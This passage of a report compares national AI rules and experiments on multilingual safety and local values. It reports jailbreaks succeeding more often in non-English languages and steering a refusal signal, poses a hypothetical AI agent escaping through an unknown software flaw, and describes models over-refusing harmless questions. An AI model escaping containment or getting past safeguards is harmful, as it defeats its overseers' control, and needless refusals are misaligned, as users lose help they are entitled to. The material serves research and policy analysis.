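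Two rules are in *direct contradiction* only if a company must break one to obey the other in the same situation. Of the several pairs of rules that look contradictory, most still allow a company to obey both.

### Honesty and political silence

Suppose a user in Shanghai asks a chatbot how many people the army killed in Beijing in June 1989. The chatbot could give the range of estimates, refuse, or say that nobody died. Refusing withholds information but isn't a lie. GB/T 45654 allows refusal if the question is among those the model must refuse, and a cautious company would surely include it.

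Under the standard, a model should refuse only requests that are obviously extreme or obviously intended to produce illegal or unhealthy content, and answer everything else. Its answers must avoid harming the national image and should fit "mainstream perception". If a user asks an ordinary question about Chinese history and the true answer is embarrassing, the model can't refuse, and the truth may count as a violation. A vague or selective answer would probably pass. The standard therefore creates some pressure to mislead, although it also forbids false and harmful information.

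Still, this doesn't contradict the two joint safety documents, which require developers to be honest about what their models can do but don't require chatbots to tell users the truth about politics. Political evasion conflicts most clearly with the truth-seeking principle in the American order, which is also a national rule. That principle applies to models that US agencies buy, whereas the Chinese standard applies to services for the public, so a company can obey both by training two versions.

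Two versions are harder to arrange for a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek releases its models this way, and the American evaluation suggests that the political habits come with the download. A developer that trains a single model for everyone therefore exports one country's rules, even though no law asks it to. (How far developers can add local values without weakening a model's safeguards is a question for experiments.)

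### Incident reports and state secrets

National secrecy rules come closer to contradicting shared safety rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share newly found vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. But China's 2021 regulations on security vulnerabilities forbid sharing information about undisclosed flaws in network products with any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

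Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes through an unknown flaw in a popular file-sharing program and reaches a server in Norway. Chinese law allows the company to tell the program's maker about the flaw, but not the Norwegian government or a rival AI laboratory until the flaw is public. If the company doesn't tell them, an international reporting system would fail when it was most needed.

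The company could report that the agent escaped and how it behaved without disclosing the flaw. Other laboratories would learn that such agents need closer monitoring, but they couldn't yet protect their own servers. An agreement that required only a description of the AI system's behaviour would fit Chinese law much better than one that also required the technical details.

Nobody yet has to obey both rules, because sharing vulnerabilities is only a proposal. The Paris Call signatories "recognize the value" of reporting incidents and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also agree to publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, without saying who decides what is sensitive. This exception avoids conflict with national secrecy laws, but a government could comply while withholding almost everything. It would suit the US government as well as China's,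 since the US centre has also stopped publishing its findings on leading models.

### Fairness and neutrality

The European and American rules on bias might also conflict. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures against it. Trump's order criticises the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

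Suppose a supplier finds that its language model ranks women's job applications lower than equally good ones from men, and retrains the model to stop this. A European authority would expect the correction. An American agency could treat it as ideological manipulation, or could approve of it because the American order also condemns discrimination by race or sex. The agency would have a much stronger objection if the supplier instead told the model to put equal numbers of men and women on every shortlist, but the AI Act doesn't require equal numbers. A supplier could probably satisfy both authorities by removing unequal treatment without setting proportions of men and women. If a European standard set a target for equal results, it could directly conflict with the American order for any supplier that sold the same system to a US agency.

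## What do experiments show about training models for local values and for safety?

A developer that releases one model worldwide gives the same safeguards to people with different languages, laws and customs. Those safeguards may fail outside English or stop the model from describing a culture accurately, and adding local values might make the model more dangerous. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, mostly by *fine-tuning* models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. A model learns to imitate good answers in supervised fine-tuning, and to favour the better of two answers in preference training.

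Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now old, so the patterns are more informative than the exact figures.

### Safeguards outside English

Government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the EU tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards, and translated them into languages such as French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable and 74% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

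Some results differed widely from that average. On attempts to get around the safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. The test used one run per language and mostly translated prompts, so small differences between languages may be noise.

The institutes also used a third AI model to judge the answers. Its judgments differed from the human annotators' on 19% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, often because it accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. So a country that can't afford human annotators can't safely replace them with a model.

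Singapore's institute led the exercise, built the tools and ran the tests in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan ran some tests of their own. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) rates Kenya's independence in this exercise as "none documented", because Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. This lack of independence is a weakness in the arrangement, but it does not show that the Kiswahili result is wrong.

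In a more open-ended exercise, testers also got past models' safeguards more often in regional languages than in English, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). More than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for bias and stereotypes in late 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*.

The pattern was less clear when the institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of them. One model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but this was true of only one of the two models.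 The pass rates partly measure skill, since an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

### Why a perfect refusal rate can mislead

A safety score can mislead when a model is weak in the language being tested. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, which has more than 200 million speakers, mostly in West Africa. The model refused all of them, but 96% of the refusals were in poor Hausa, and it often failed to engage with the prompt at all. It also did badly on 200 harmless prompts, which suggests it looked safe mainly because it couldn't write Hausa well enough to be harmful.

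The team then fine-tuned the model on 3,000 hand-corrected examples, with or without 7,000 raw machine translations. Every version still refused all the harmful prompts, so the versions differed only on the other measures.

| Version of the model | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness score (0 to 1) | Language quality of refusals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Supervised, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
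| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Supervised and preference training, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Supervised training improved the model's Hausa but made it refuse too many harmless questions. Preference training corrected most of the excess refusals but ruined the Hausa again. No version was safe, helpful and fluent at once. Another AI model, Gemini, gave all the scores. In the joint tests, AI judges' ratings differed from people's especially often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which suggests some caution about using AI judges for African languages.

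Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, which are "low-resource" because models have little text in them to train on. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity on harmful English prompts and on safe ones. The difference between the two averages is the "refusal direction", a pattern that earlier work had linked to refusing. They then measured how much of this pattern appeared when the harmful prompts were in an African language. Of the twelve combinations of language and model in their main results, eleven kept less than 10% of the English signal, and six had a negative value for directly translated prompts. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which kept 27%.

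Native speakers had also rewritten the translated prompts to sound natural in their own culture, but this made no consistent difference. In Llama, both kinds of Swahili prompt kept about 27%, while in most other cases both kept almost nothing. Language therefore seems to matter more here than cultural phrasing.

A model with a weak signal won't necessarily give a harmful answer, since it could refuse through another internal mechanism or, like the Hausa model, be unable to answer. This may be why the internal results look much worse than the institutes' results for Kiswahili, which came from reading the models' answers.

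### Knowledge behind a refusal

Safety training can also make a model refuse to describe what people in a country believe, which from outside looks the same as lacking that knowledge. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They put 864 survey questions to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 of the questions, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality, as likely targets of safety training.

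The score for an answer is 1 minus its distance from the national average as a fraction of the scale's length. Suppose people in a country average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, which is 3 points long. A model that answers 1.9 is off by 1.5 points, so it scores 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5.

A refusal has no number to score, so the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer just before it refused. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, including "1", "2", "3" and "4", even if it ends up writing "I cannot answer". Suppose those four numbers get probabilities of 1%, 1%, 3% and 5%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%, which gives an average of 3.2. Treated as the model's answer, that average would have scored 0.93. When models did answer, this method picked the same option as the written answer 92.5% of the time.

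On the 29 sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, against 0.690 for the answers models gave freely. The hidden answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models that had safety or similar training. Zahraei and colleagues call this an *alignment veto*, meaning the training blocks an answer without erasing the knowledge behind it.

The small difference in averages is weak evidence on its own. Models refused questions about homosexuality most often and answered questions about gender equality readily but badly, so part of the gap may come from comparing different topics. The average gap did not reappear on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions.

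Better evidence comes from changing a model's internal refusal signal while it writes. When the researchers weakened the signal, a model that had been refusing gave the answer it had already encoded, and when they strengthened it, refusals rose to 100%. The training history of OLMo-32B supports the same conclusion. Its refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% over three stages of training, while the accuracy of its answers didn't fall.

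Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 questions into three groups by how models performed. On eleven, models often refused to answer but were fairly accurate when they answered. On nine, mostly about gender equality, they answered freely but got the national average wrong, so removing refusals would not help. The models handled the remaining nine reasonably well.

Asking in the local language didn't fix this. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered accuracy by 0.05 on average, perhaps because most models are weaker in those languages. When asked in Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on two-thirds of the questions, compared with just under half in English. Local ownership may not help either. ALLaM, an Arabic-focused model from Saudi Arabia, had the largest gap between its refusals of sensitive and benign questions.

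Many of these refusals protect nobody. A model can report that most people in a country disapprove of homosexuality without expressing disapproval itself. Models refused less often and answered more accurately when the researchers asked how an average person from a country would respond than when they asked the model to play that person. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions and almost no extra refusals, so safety training doesn't have to suppress this knowledge.

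### Global harms and local harms

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether one model could learn about both widely recognised and culturally specific harms. The researchers paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts in each language and label every prompt as global or local. A *global harm* is one that people everywhere recognise, such as encouraging suicide. A *local harm* is one that people need knowledge of a culture or its history to recognise. For example, to see the harm in a Filipino prompt about why the Badjao should not receive an education, a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out.

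The researchers used another model to produce variations on some of these prompts, and had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers to each. They mixed the results with ordinary training data and used the mixture to fine-tune Aya 23, a multilingual model, in six languages. The table gives the share of harmful answers after supervised and preference training. The original model's figures are calculated from the reductions the researchers report.

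| Safety examples used in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | About 26% | About 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Global and local | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on examples of either kind of harm reduced both kinds overall, although harmful answers to local prompts in French increased. The model also became better at ordinary tasks, and judges preferred its answers to the original model's 71% of the time. Training on local examples alone worked better than training on both kinds together, which is odd, and someone should repeat that result before anyone relies on it.

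GPT-4 was too lenient in judging harm. In a sample of the trained model's answers that human annotators also checked, GPT-4 rated 14% as harmful, while the annotators rated 31% as harmful. That was still a large improvement from the 57% the annotators found before training.

The experiment shows that local knowledge and safety can support each other, but not that local *values* and safety always do. In the Badjao example, a model needed local information to apply the principle that children should not miss school because of their ethnicity, but the principle itself is not unique to the Philippines.

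### Testing answers against national norms and laws

Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) went further in *SAFEWORLD* by making a country's own norms and laws the standard. They had GPT-4-turbo write 100 guidelines for each of 50 countries, then more for regions and ethnic groups. Other AI tools and human annotators checked the guidelines. One is that a green hat is an offensive gift in China.

The team built 2,342 questions of four types from these guidelines. The first type describes a situation that breaks a rule in a particular place, and the model should point this out. The second names no place, so the model should mention the main regions where the behaviour would cause trouble. The third describes harmless behaviour, to catch models that raise false alarms. The fourth asks the model to compare cultures or impose one group's rules on another, which it should decline to do.

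The scoring checks whether the model gave the right type of response and whether it named the right rules. If a model names four rules and two of them are among the three on the answer sheet, it scores 50% for accuracy and 67% for coverage. A separate check looks for web evidence of rules the answer sheet may omit.

Yin and colleagues then trained a small model with pairs of good and bad answers. Some bad answers were wrong only in the rule they cited, and others only in the way they responded. The trained model beat GPT-4o on all three parts of the test and kept its performance on general safety tests.

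This is good evidence that a small model can learn many countries' rules without losing its safeguards. But Yin and colleagues define "legal safety" as following government policies, so a model could score well by warning a journalist not to break a censorship law. That advice may be useful, but it doesn't make the law a safety measure. If a model declines to compare legal systems, users also can't use it to find out which of two laws better protects free speech.

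*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2026) reports even larger gains from preference training with data on 11 cultures, which cut Mistral-7B's rate of culturally harmful answers from 72% to 3%. As the Hausa study showed, such a reduction is much more meaningful if the model still answers harmless questions well.

### Giving a model a set of values

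Some researchers train models to express chosen values instead of teaching them facts about a culture. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 values, including honesty, empathy, fairness and deception. They used pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value, and trained the model to prefer that answer even if the original data had marked it as worse. They repeated this for eight versions of three open models.

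Training for positive values made the models safer. But training for each value, good or bad, made them sound more human, and they became more validating and sycophantic. Training for one value also changed how often a model expressed others. A government that ordered a more "respectful" chatbot might therefore get one that agrees with users too readily.

Arora and colleagues build on a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, which found that models tuned to the ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as achievement and benevolence, produced more harmful output than untuned models. The two results are compatible because the studies used different values and training methods, and a model trained to put power first may well give worse advice than one trained to be honest.

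*When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) shows the trade-off more directly by giving models personas with particular values, some of which led to harmful answers. Fine-tuning reduced the harm score by 0.15 for one Qwen3 model and 0.37 for another, and the models stayed fairly faithful to their personas. Ignoring the persona altogether was safer still. When following a value profile would mean doing something harmful, a model has to be less faithful or less safe, although training can make the trade-off smaller.

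A model trained on one profile of "national" values would also suit some of the country's citizens better than others. *Model vs. User* (2026) points out that fine-tuning fixes the profile in advance and leaves little room for users who hold different values.

### The same rights in different languages

A model can also express different values in different languages without being asked to. Samway and colleagues wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and translated them into seven other languages. They asked eleven models to respond freely, and another model rated each response from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement).

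Most models endorsed restrictions on rights noticeably more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, varied most by language, averaging 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil rights, and accepted more restrictions during natural disasters than during civil unrest.

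Chinese censorship would not explain the Hindi result, even if it explains the Chinese one. The scores also don't show what Chinese or Hindi speakers think, because an American model wrote all the scenarios in English and software translated them. A simple instruction to defend individual rights or government authority shifted the scores substantially, so they don't reflect fixed beliefs.

The comparison with people is more worrying, though it involved only four people rating 20 of the scenarios. Nine of the eleven models differed significantly from the human ratings when they replied freely, mostly by endorsing more restrictions, but none did when they had to choose a number from 1 to 5. A regulator could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on the test's format.

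### What counts as a country's values

Researchers usually measure local values with surveys, annotators or written law, and each can produce a misleading picture.

The average of a survey's answers can match nobody's opinion. Suppose half a country answers 1 and half answers 4 to a question about women's work. The average is 2.5, so on Zahraei and colleagues' scale a model that answers 2 scores 0.83, although it agrees with nobody, while a model that agrees with half the country by answering 4 scores 0.5. The researchers therefore also compared the full spread of answers. By that measure, models did worse when asked about an "average" person, because their answers became less varied than people's real opinions. Surveys may also miss unpopular views that people hide from interviewers.

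Surveys work even less well on models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that models change their answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and that advanced models cluster around an idealised set of values. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trains models on survey-style ratings but warns against relying on this method alone for safety, because such ratings capture only simplified preferences.

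Annotators can explain insults that surveys miss, but the judgments of a few people may be used to represent millions. In the institutes' joint test, Canada judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, although about 90% of native speakers live in south and southeast China. This made some prompts invalid because the law differed. The Hausa study excluded privacy violations and white-collar crime from its training data as Western or unimportant locally, yet Nigeria, where many Hausa speakers live, has a data protection law. Annotators can also disagree with each other. For 46% of the examples in Arora and colleagues' study, they could not agree on whether any value was present.

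Written law is easier to check, but it records what a government decided, which many citizens may oppose. An American model generated SafeWorld's unwritten norms, and local annotators then checked them, but they could reject a false norm more easily than notice a missing one.

### What more data can fix

Most of the failures in low-resource languages, such as writing poor Hausa or missing an insult against the Badjao, come from poor coverage rather than conflicting values. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found several remedies that worked. For Hindi, 40,000 carefully selected examples did at least as well as 200,000 unselected ones. Local examples improved a moderation tool for Singapore, while crude translations made it worse. Researchers have also transferred some safeguards between languages by adjusting small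 parts of a model, which could help countries with little data.

However, according to the same review, fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even if all the examples are harmless. A national laboratory that adapts a foreign model should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, in the old languages as well as the new one. Adding safety examples to the training data would probably reduce this technical side effect.

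More data would not settle what a model should do with a majority's opinion. With better surveys, a model could learn exactly how many people in a country think that a wife should obey her husband, but someone would still have to decide whether it should base its advice on that view when a woman asks about leaving a violent marriage. Advice that follows the local majority could put her in danger.

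Data also can't resolve a conflict in which the local rule requires silence or a misleading answer. Excellent Chinese and a full knowledge of Chinese history would help a model tell the truth about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but they would also help it avoid doing so. None of these experiments trained a model to follow a national political rule and then checked whether it became more willing to help with weapons or cyberattacks. So far, the evidence that local values and safety can coexist comes mainly from work on customs, insults and ordinary laws, which are easier cases.

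## Which rules should be universal, which local, and who should decide?

Experiments can show whether a model can follow a local rule while keeping its safeguards, but not whether it should follow that rule. Almost everyone agrees that chatbots should not explain how to make a biological weapon anywhere, and that German inheritance law should not govern estates in Egypt. People disagree about the rules in between, especially those on political speech, and about who has the right to decide which rules are universal and which are local. Universalists, pluralists, defenders of national sovereignty and supporters of a layered system each give a different answer.

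### Universal rules

Universalists want common rules for two reasons. Some harms cross borders, so a country that lets chatbots help with dangerous viruses puts everybody at risk. People also have rights that their own government may not take away. These reasons don't always lead to the same rules, because a government that censors its own citizens may do little harm to foreigners.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons why national values are not enough. First, governing a territory doesn't give someone the right to decide how AI is used there, since some practices are oppressive even where most people support them. Second, decent people in different countries will conflict if each side follows only its own idea of justice. Third, advanced AI may be hard to divide into national versions. Governments have tried to shape the internet for decades,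 but its basic protocols still affect all its users.

Gabriel sees human rights as promising common ground because people can accept them for different reasons. One person may think life is sacred, while another thinks rights are a proven way to reduce harm. Writers have drawn on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions to defend human rights. International law also treats the bans on slavery, torture and genocide as binding on every state, including those that have signed no treaty against them.

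Agreement shrinks as the rules become more precise. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed substantially on what these terms meant and how to apply them, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Governments also agree more readily on prohibiting harm than on a universal right to goods such as health care, yet prohibitions alone give an AI assistant little guidance on what it should do. Gabriel concludes that talk of a global consensus might be premature.

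### Pluralism

Pluralists start from the American philosopher John Rawls's claim that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Gabriel applies this to AI, arguing that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on those who disagreed. A pluralist can still believe that some moral views are wrong.

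Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the assumption that people would agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information. They would rather have AI developers learn from courts and legislatures, which let people live together without agreeing. Communities would shape the AI systems they use, within limits that apply to the whole society. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority. Leibo and colleagues doubt that even a minimal principle is neutral. Almost everyone supports preventing human extinction, for example, but a policy to prevent it requires sacrifices, and someone must decide which sacrifices are acceptable and who makes them.

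A single model can also be pluralistic, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways. Suppose 70% of people in a country think adults must support their elderly parents, and 30% disagree. An *Overton pluralistic* model would present both views. A *steerable* model would answer from whichever perspective the user or developer chose. A *distributional* model would give the majority view in about 70% of its answers. Steering is a popular way to fit models to particular cultures, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

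Under these three methods, someone still has to choose which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives a model may adopt and which population it should copy, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. A model that copies a population will also repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

The courts and legislatures that Leibo and colleagues admire have a similar weakness, since they manage disagreement well only if people can use them freely. Where a ruling party appoints the judges and censors the newspapers, the "community" that customises a chatbot may be the party itself. Leibo and colleagues accept that pluralism often depends on a few widely held rules, such as the condemnation of war crimes, though they regard these rules as human inventions that people must keep defending. Accepting such rules brings them closer to the universalists than their starting point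 suggests.

### National sovereignty

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, declared that every country has the right to set its own rules for AI. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global system, and warned that standards must not keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market.

The best argument against universal rules concerns who writes them. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025), 118 countries had no part in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries, all in the Global North, took part in all of them. Such a group may write good rules, but it can't claim that the world agreed to them. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South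 African Institute of International Affairs, adds that whoever owns the infrastructure can set its terms. The United States and China host about 86% of the world's data centre capacity.

Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, makes a similar argument about values. Technology companies want their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Varshney asks to whom a model is helpful or harmless. In his view, a company acts like a colonial power if it builds its own ethics into a closed model and treats them as correct for everyone. He extends this criticism to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic included in the principles for its model Claude. He prefers open models that communities can adapt. For instance, the organisation Jacaranda Health trained Meta's Llama 2 further in Kiswahili so that it could answer questions about health and farming in East Africa. (Varshney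 works for IBM, which belongs to an alliance that promotes open models, so his remedy would also suit his employer. He discloses this.)

However, protecting a state from foreign pressure doesn't necessarily make its citizens freer. Varshney wants values to come from the communities that use a model, and a government can silence those communities as effectively as a foreign company can. He points out that Hindu nationalists have misused decolonial arguments to justify laws and vigilante violence against Muslims.

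Local values need not conflict with human rights. For example, the African Union's AI strategy has a category called "risks to African values" that includes damage to human rights and democracy alongside the loss of native knowledge and cultural identity (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*).

The BRICS leaders leave some room for common rules too. In 2025 they wrote that countries may regulate AI "while upholding fundamental rights", and called for collective protection against malicious uses. In their September 2026 summit declaration, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026), they support human rights for all "while respecting national circumstances". Depending on who interprets it, this phrase could mean that circumstances affect how a government protects a right, or that they excuse the government from protecting it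 at all.

### A common minimum

Some people from each camp support a layered system, with a short list of common requirements and local rules added to it. Sorensen and colleagues want to let users customise models within guardrails. Varshney borrows a distinction from Hindu thought between common duties, such as not harming living beings, and duties that depend on a person's situation, such as a soldier's duty in battle. The Tony Blair Institute recommends regulations that are "both locally relevant and globally aligned".

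A common minimum is attractive because countries need to agree on only a few things. But governments can all support having one while disagreeing about what belongs in it, in which case they still disagree about which rules should be universal and which local.

There is a strong case for making a rule universal if an exception in one country would endanger people elsewhere. There is also a good case for holding a country to a rule it has already accepted in a binding treaty. Other rules could be local by default. This approach would make a ban on AI help with biological weapons universal and leave most rules about manners and family customs to each country.

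The test works poorly for political speech. China has not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, so a layered system that relied on ratified treaties would not protect a Chinese user's access to political information. Universalists would object, with good reason, that the governments most hostile to free speech could escape the rule by refusing to ratify the treaty. If the common minimum included free speech anyway, those governments might reject the whole system, including the rules on weapons. Two separate documents, one on cross-border dangers and one on rights, would be easier to agree on, because a dispute over rights would not block the rules on cross-border dangers.

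Technical committees are poorly placed to decide which rules should be universal and which local. Some of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed doubted that standards bodies could handle questions of value, because they usually settle disagreements on technical grounds. One international report on AI bias treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness. Another interviewee gave the example of the American "four-fifths rule", under which selecting one group at less than 80% of another group's rate may indicate discrimination. If a company interviews 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the women's rate is 76% of the men's, which is below the threshold. The interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

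The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, would rather build agreement through the UN. The UN's scientific panel on AI would supply evidence, and governments would discuss it in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This would include the countries that other initiatives leave out. But governments would still represent their citizens, including governments that don't let their citizens express their own views.

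### How trade law handles local exceptions

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has faced a version of this problem since 1995. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective, such as protecting national security, health or the environment, or preventing deception. Its regulation must also restrict trade no more than necessary. Roberts and Ziosi point out that the exceptions are broad and that standards diverge in practice.

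In 2000 the WTO committee in charge of the agreement adopted six principles for bodies that write international standards:

- *Transparency*: publish proposals and allow time for comments.
- *Openness*: let the relevant bodies of all WTO members take part.
- *Impartiality and consensus*: don't favour a particular supplier, country or region.
- *Effectiveness and relevance*: meet a real need, and specify performance instead of design where possible.
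- *Coherence*: avoid duplicating or contradicting other international standards.
- *Development dimension*: help developing countries to take part.

Mexico argued that the United States should have based its "dolphin-safe" tuna label on a standard from an international conservation agreement. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument under the principle of openness, because new countries could join that agreement only by invitation. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that three American companies are planning would probably fail the same test. SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, is open to every country's national body and had 45 participating members and 25 observers when Roberts and Ziosi wrote. But their interviewees said that members from the Global South often abstained from voting.

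A trade dispute about sardines is relevant to local values. The European Union allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as preserved sardines. The international food standard also allowed Peru to sell a related species under a name such as "Peruvian sardines". The EU argued that its consumers expected the word to mean the European fish, and lost in 2002. The panel that first heard the case warned that a government could create an expectation by law and then use that expectation to justify the law. A government could similarly censor an event for thirty years, then justify restrictions on chatbots by reporting that its citizens don't want them to discuss it.

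The WTO's agreement on technical barriers covers goods, such as a talking toy, but an online chatbot is probably a service. The WTO's separate agreement on services allows exceptions to protect public morals and public order, and governments have had wide freedom to define their public morals. In a 2009 case about imported books and films, the United States didn't challenge China's right to screen their content. China lost because it also restricted who could import them, when it could have protected public morals by screening the content itself. Trade law therefore limits how a government enforces its values more than which values it chooses. Enforcement of WTO rules is also weak because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019.

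### How a human rights court gives countries room

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind 46 countries, does examine the values themselves. It allows governments a *margin of appreciation*, which is room to judge what a right requires in local conditions. In 1976 it let Britain punish the publisher of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a book for schoolchildren with a section on sex, although the book circulated freely in much of Europe. The judges found that European countries had no uniform view of morals and thought national authorities were usually better placed to judge what their society needed.

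The margin depends on the subject. Governments have no margin to torture people and very little to restrict political speech, but they have more on morals and religion, especially where European countries disagree. The margin can also shrink over time. In 2010 the Court held that Austria did not have to let same-sex couples marry. In 2023 it held that Russia should have given same-sex couples some form of legal recognition, partly because most European countries had done so by then.

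Majority opinion doesn't settle a case, either. In 1981 the Court ruled against Northern Ireland's criminal ban on sex between men. It accepted that many people there sincerely opposed changing the law, but found that this did not justify punishing consenting adults for their private lives.

A similar approach to AI would give countries no room to set their own rules on weapons, little on political information and a lot on manners or religious customs. It would also need something like the Court, where individuals can bring cases against governments and judges from many countries decide them. No court of this kind covers the whole world, and chatbot users have no comparable way to challenge a technical standard. Even with such a court, if the margin depends on how many countries agree, a minority that most countries mistreat may get little protection.

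### One assistant in three countries

Suppose a company offers the same assistant in Germany, China and Egypt. In each country, one user asks for help making a flu virus spread more easily between people, another asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989, and a third asks how she and her brother will divide their father's estate.

| Position | Flu virus | Beijing, June 1989 | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
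| Universalist | Refuse everywhere | Answer truthfully everywhere | Explain the local law and any unequal treatment of women |
| Pluralist | Refuse everywhere | Give the established facts and the range of reasonable estimates | Explain the local law and, if useful, different views of it |
| Sovereignty | Refuse under each country's law | Follow each country's law | Explain the local law and leave criticism to its citizens |
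| Layered | Refuse everywhere | Depends on whether the minimum protects political information | Explain the local law, with room for local rules on tone |

All four positions lead to a refusal on the flu virus. International law already supports that refusal, because a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to outlaw the making of biological weapons by private groups and individuals. The disagreement is over exceptions. A vaccine laboratory in Cairo might have a good reason to ask for help that the assistant refuses to give the public. A defender of sovereignty could fairly object if an American company alone decided which laboratories to trust. A common minimum should therefore specify who grants exceptions and how a laboratory can apply.

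The question about Beijing divides the positions most. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which people can verify, from reasonable ones, for which the evidence is inconclusive. It is well documented that soldiers killed protesters, but the number of deaths is uncertain. They suggest surveying a population as one way to find the reasonable answers. In China, the results would partly reflect censorship, so a pluralist would need evidence from elsewhere.

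If governments can't agree to protect political information, a common minimum could at least forbid false answers and require the assistant to say that it can't discuss the event in China. A universalist would still rightly call this censorship, but the user would know that something was missing.

Some local rules about history leave people able to learn the truth. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted convictions for it. A German user can still learn from the assistant what happened in the Holocaust, whereas a ban on discussing the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989 prevents users from learning about it.

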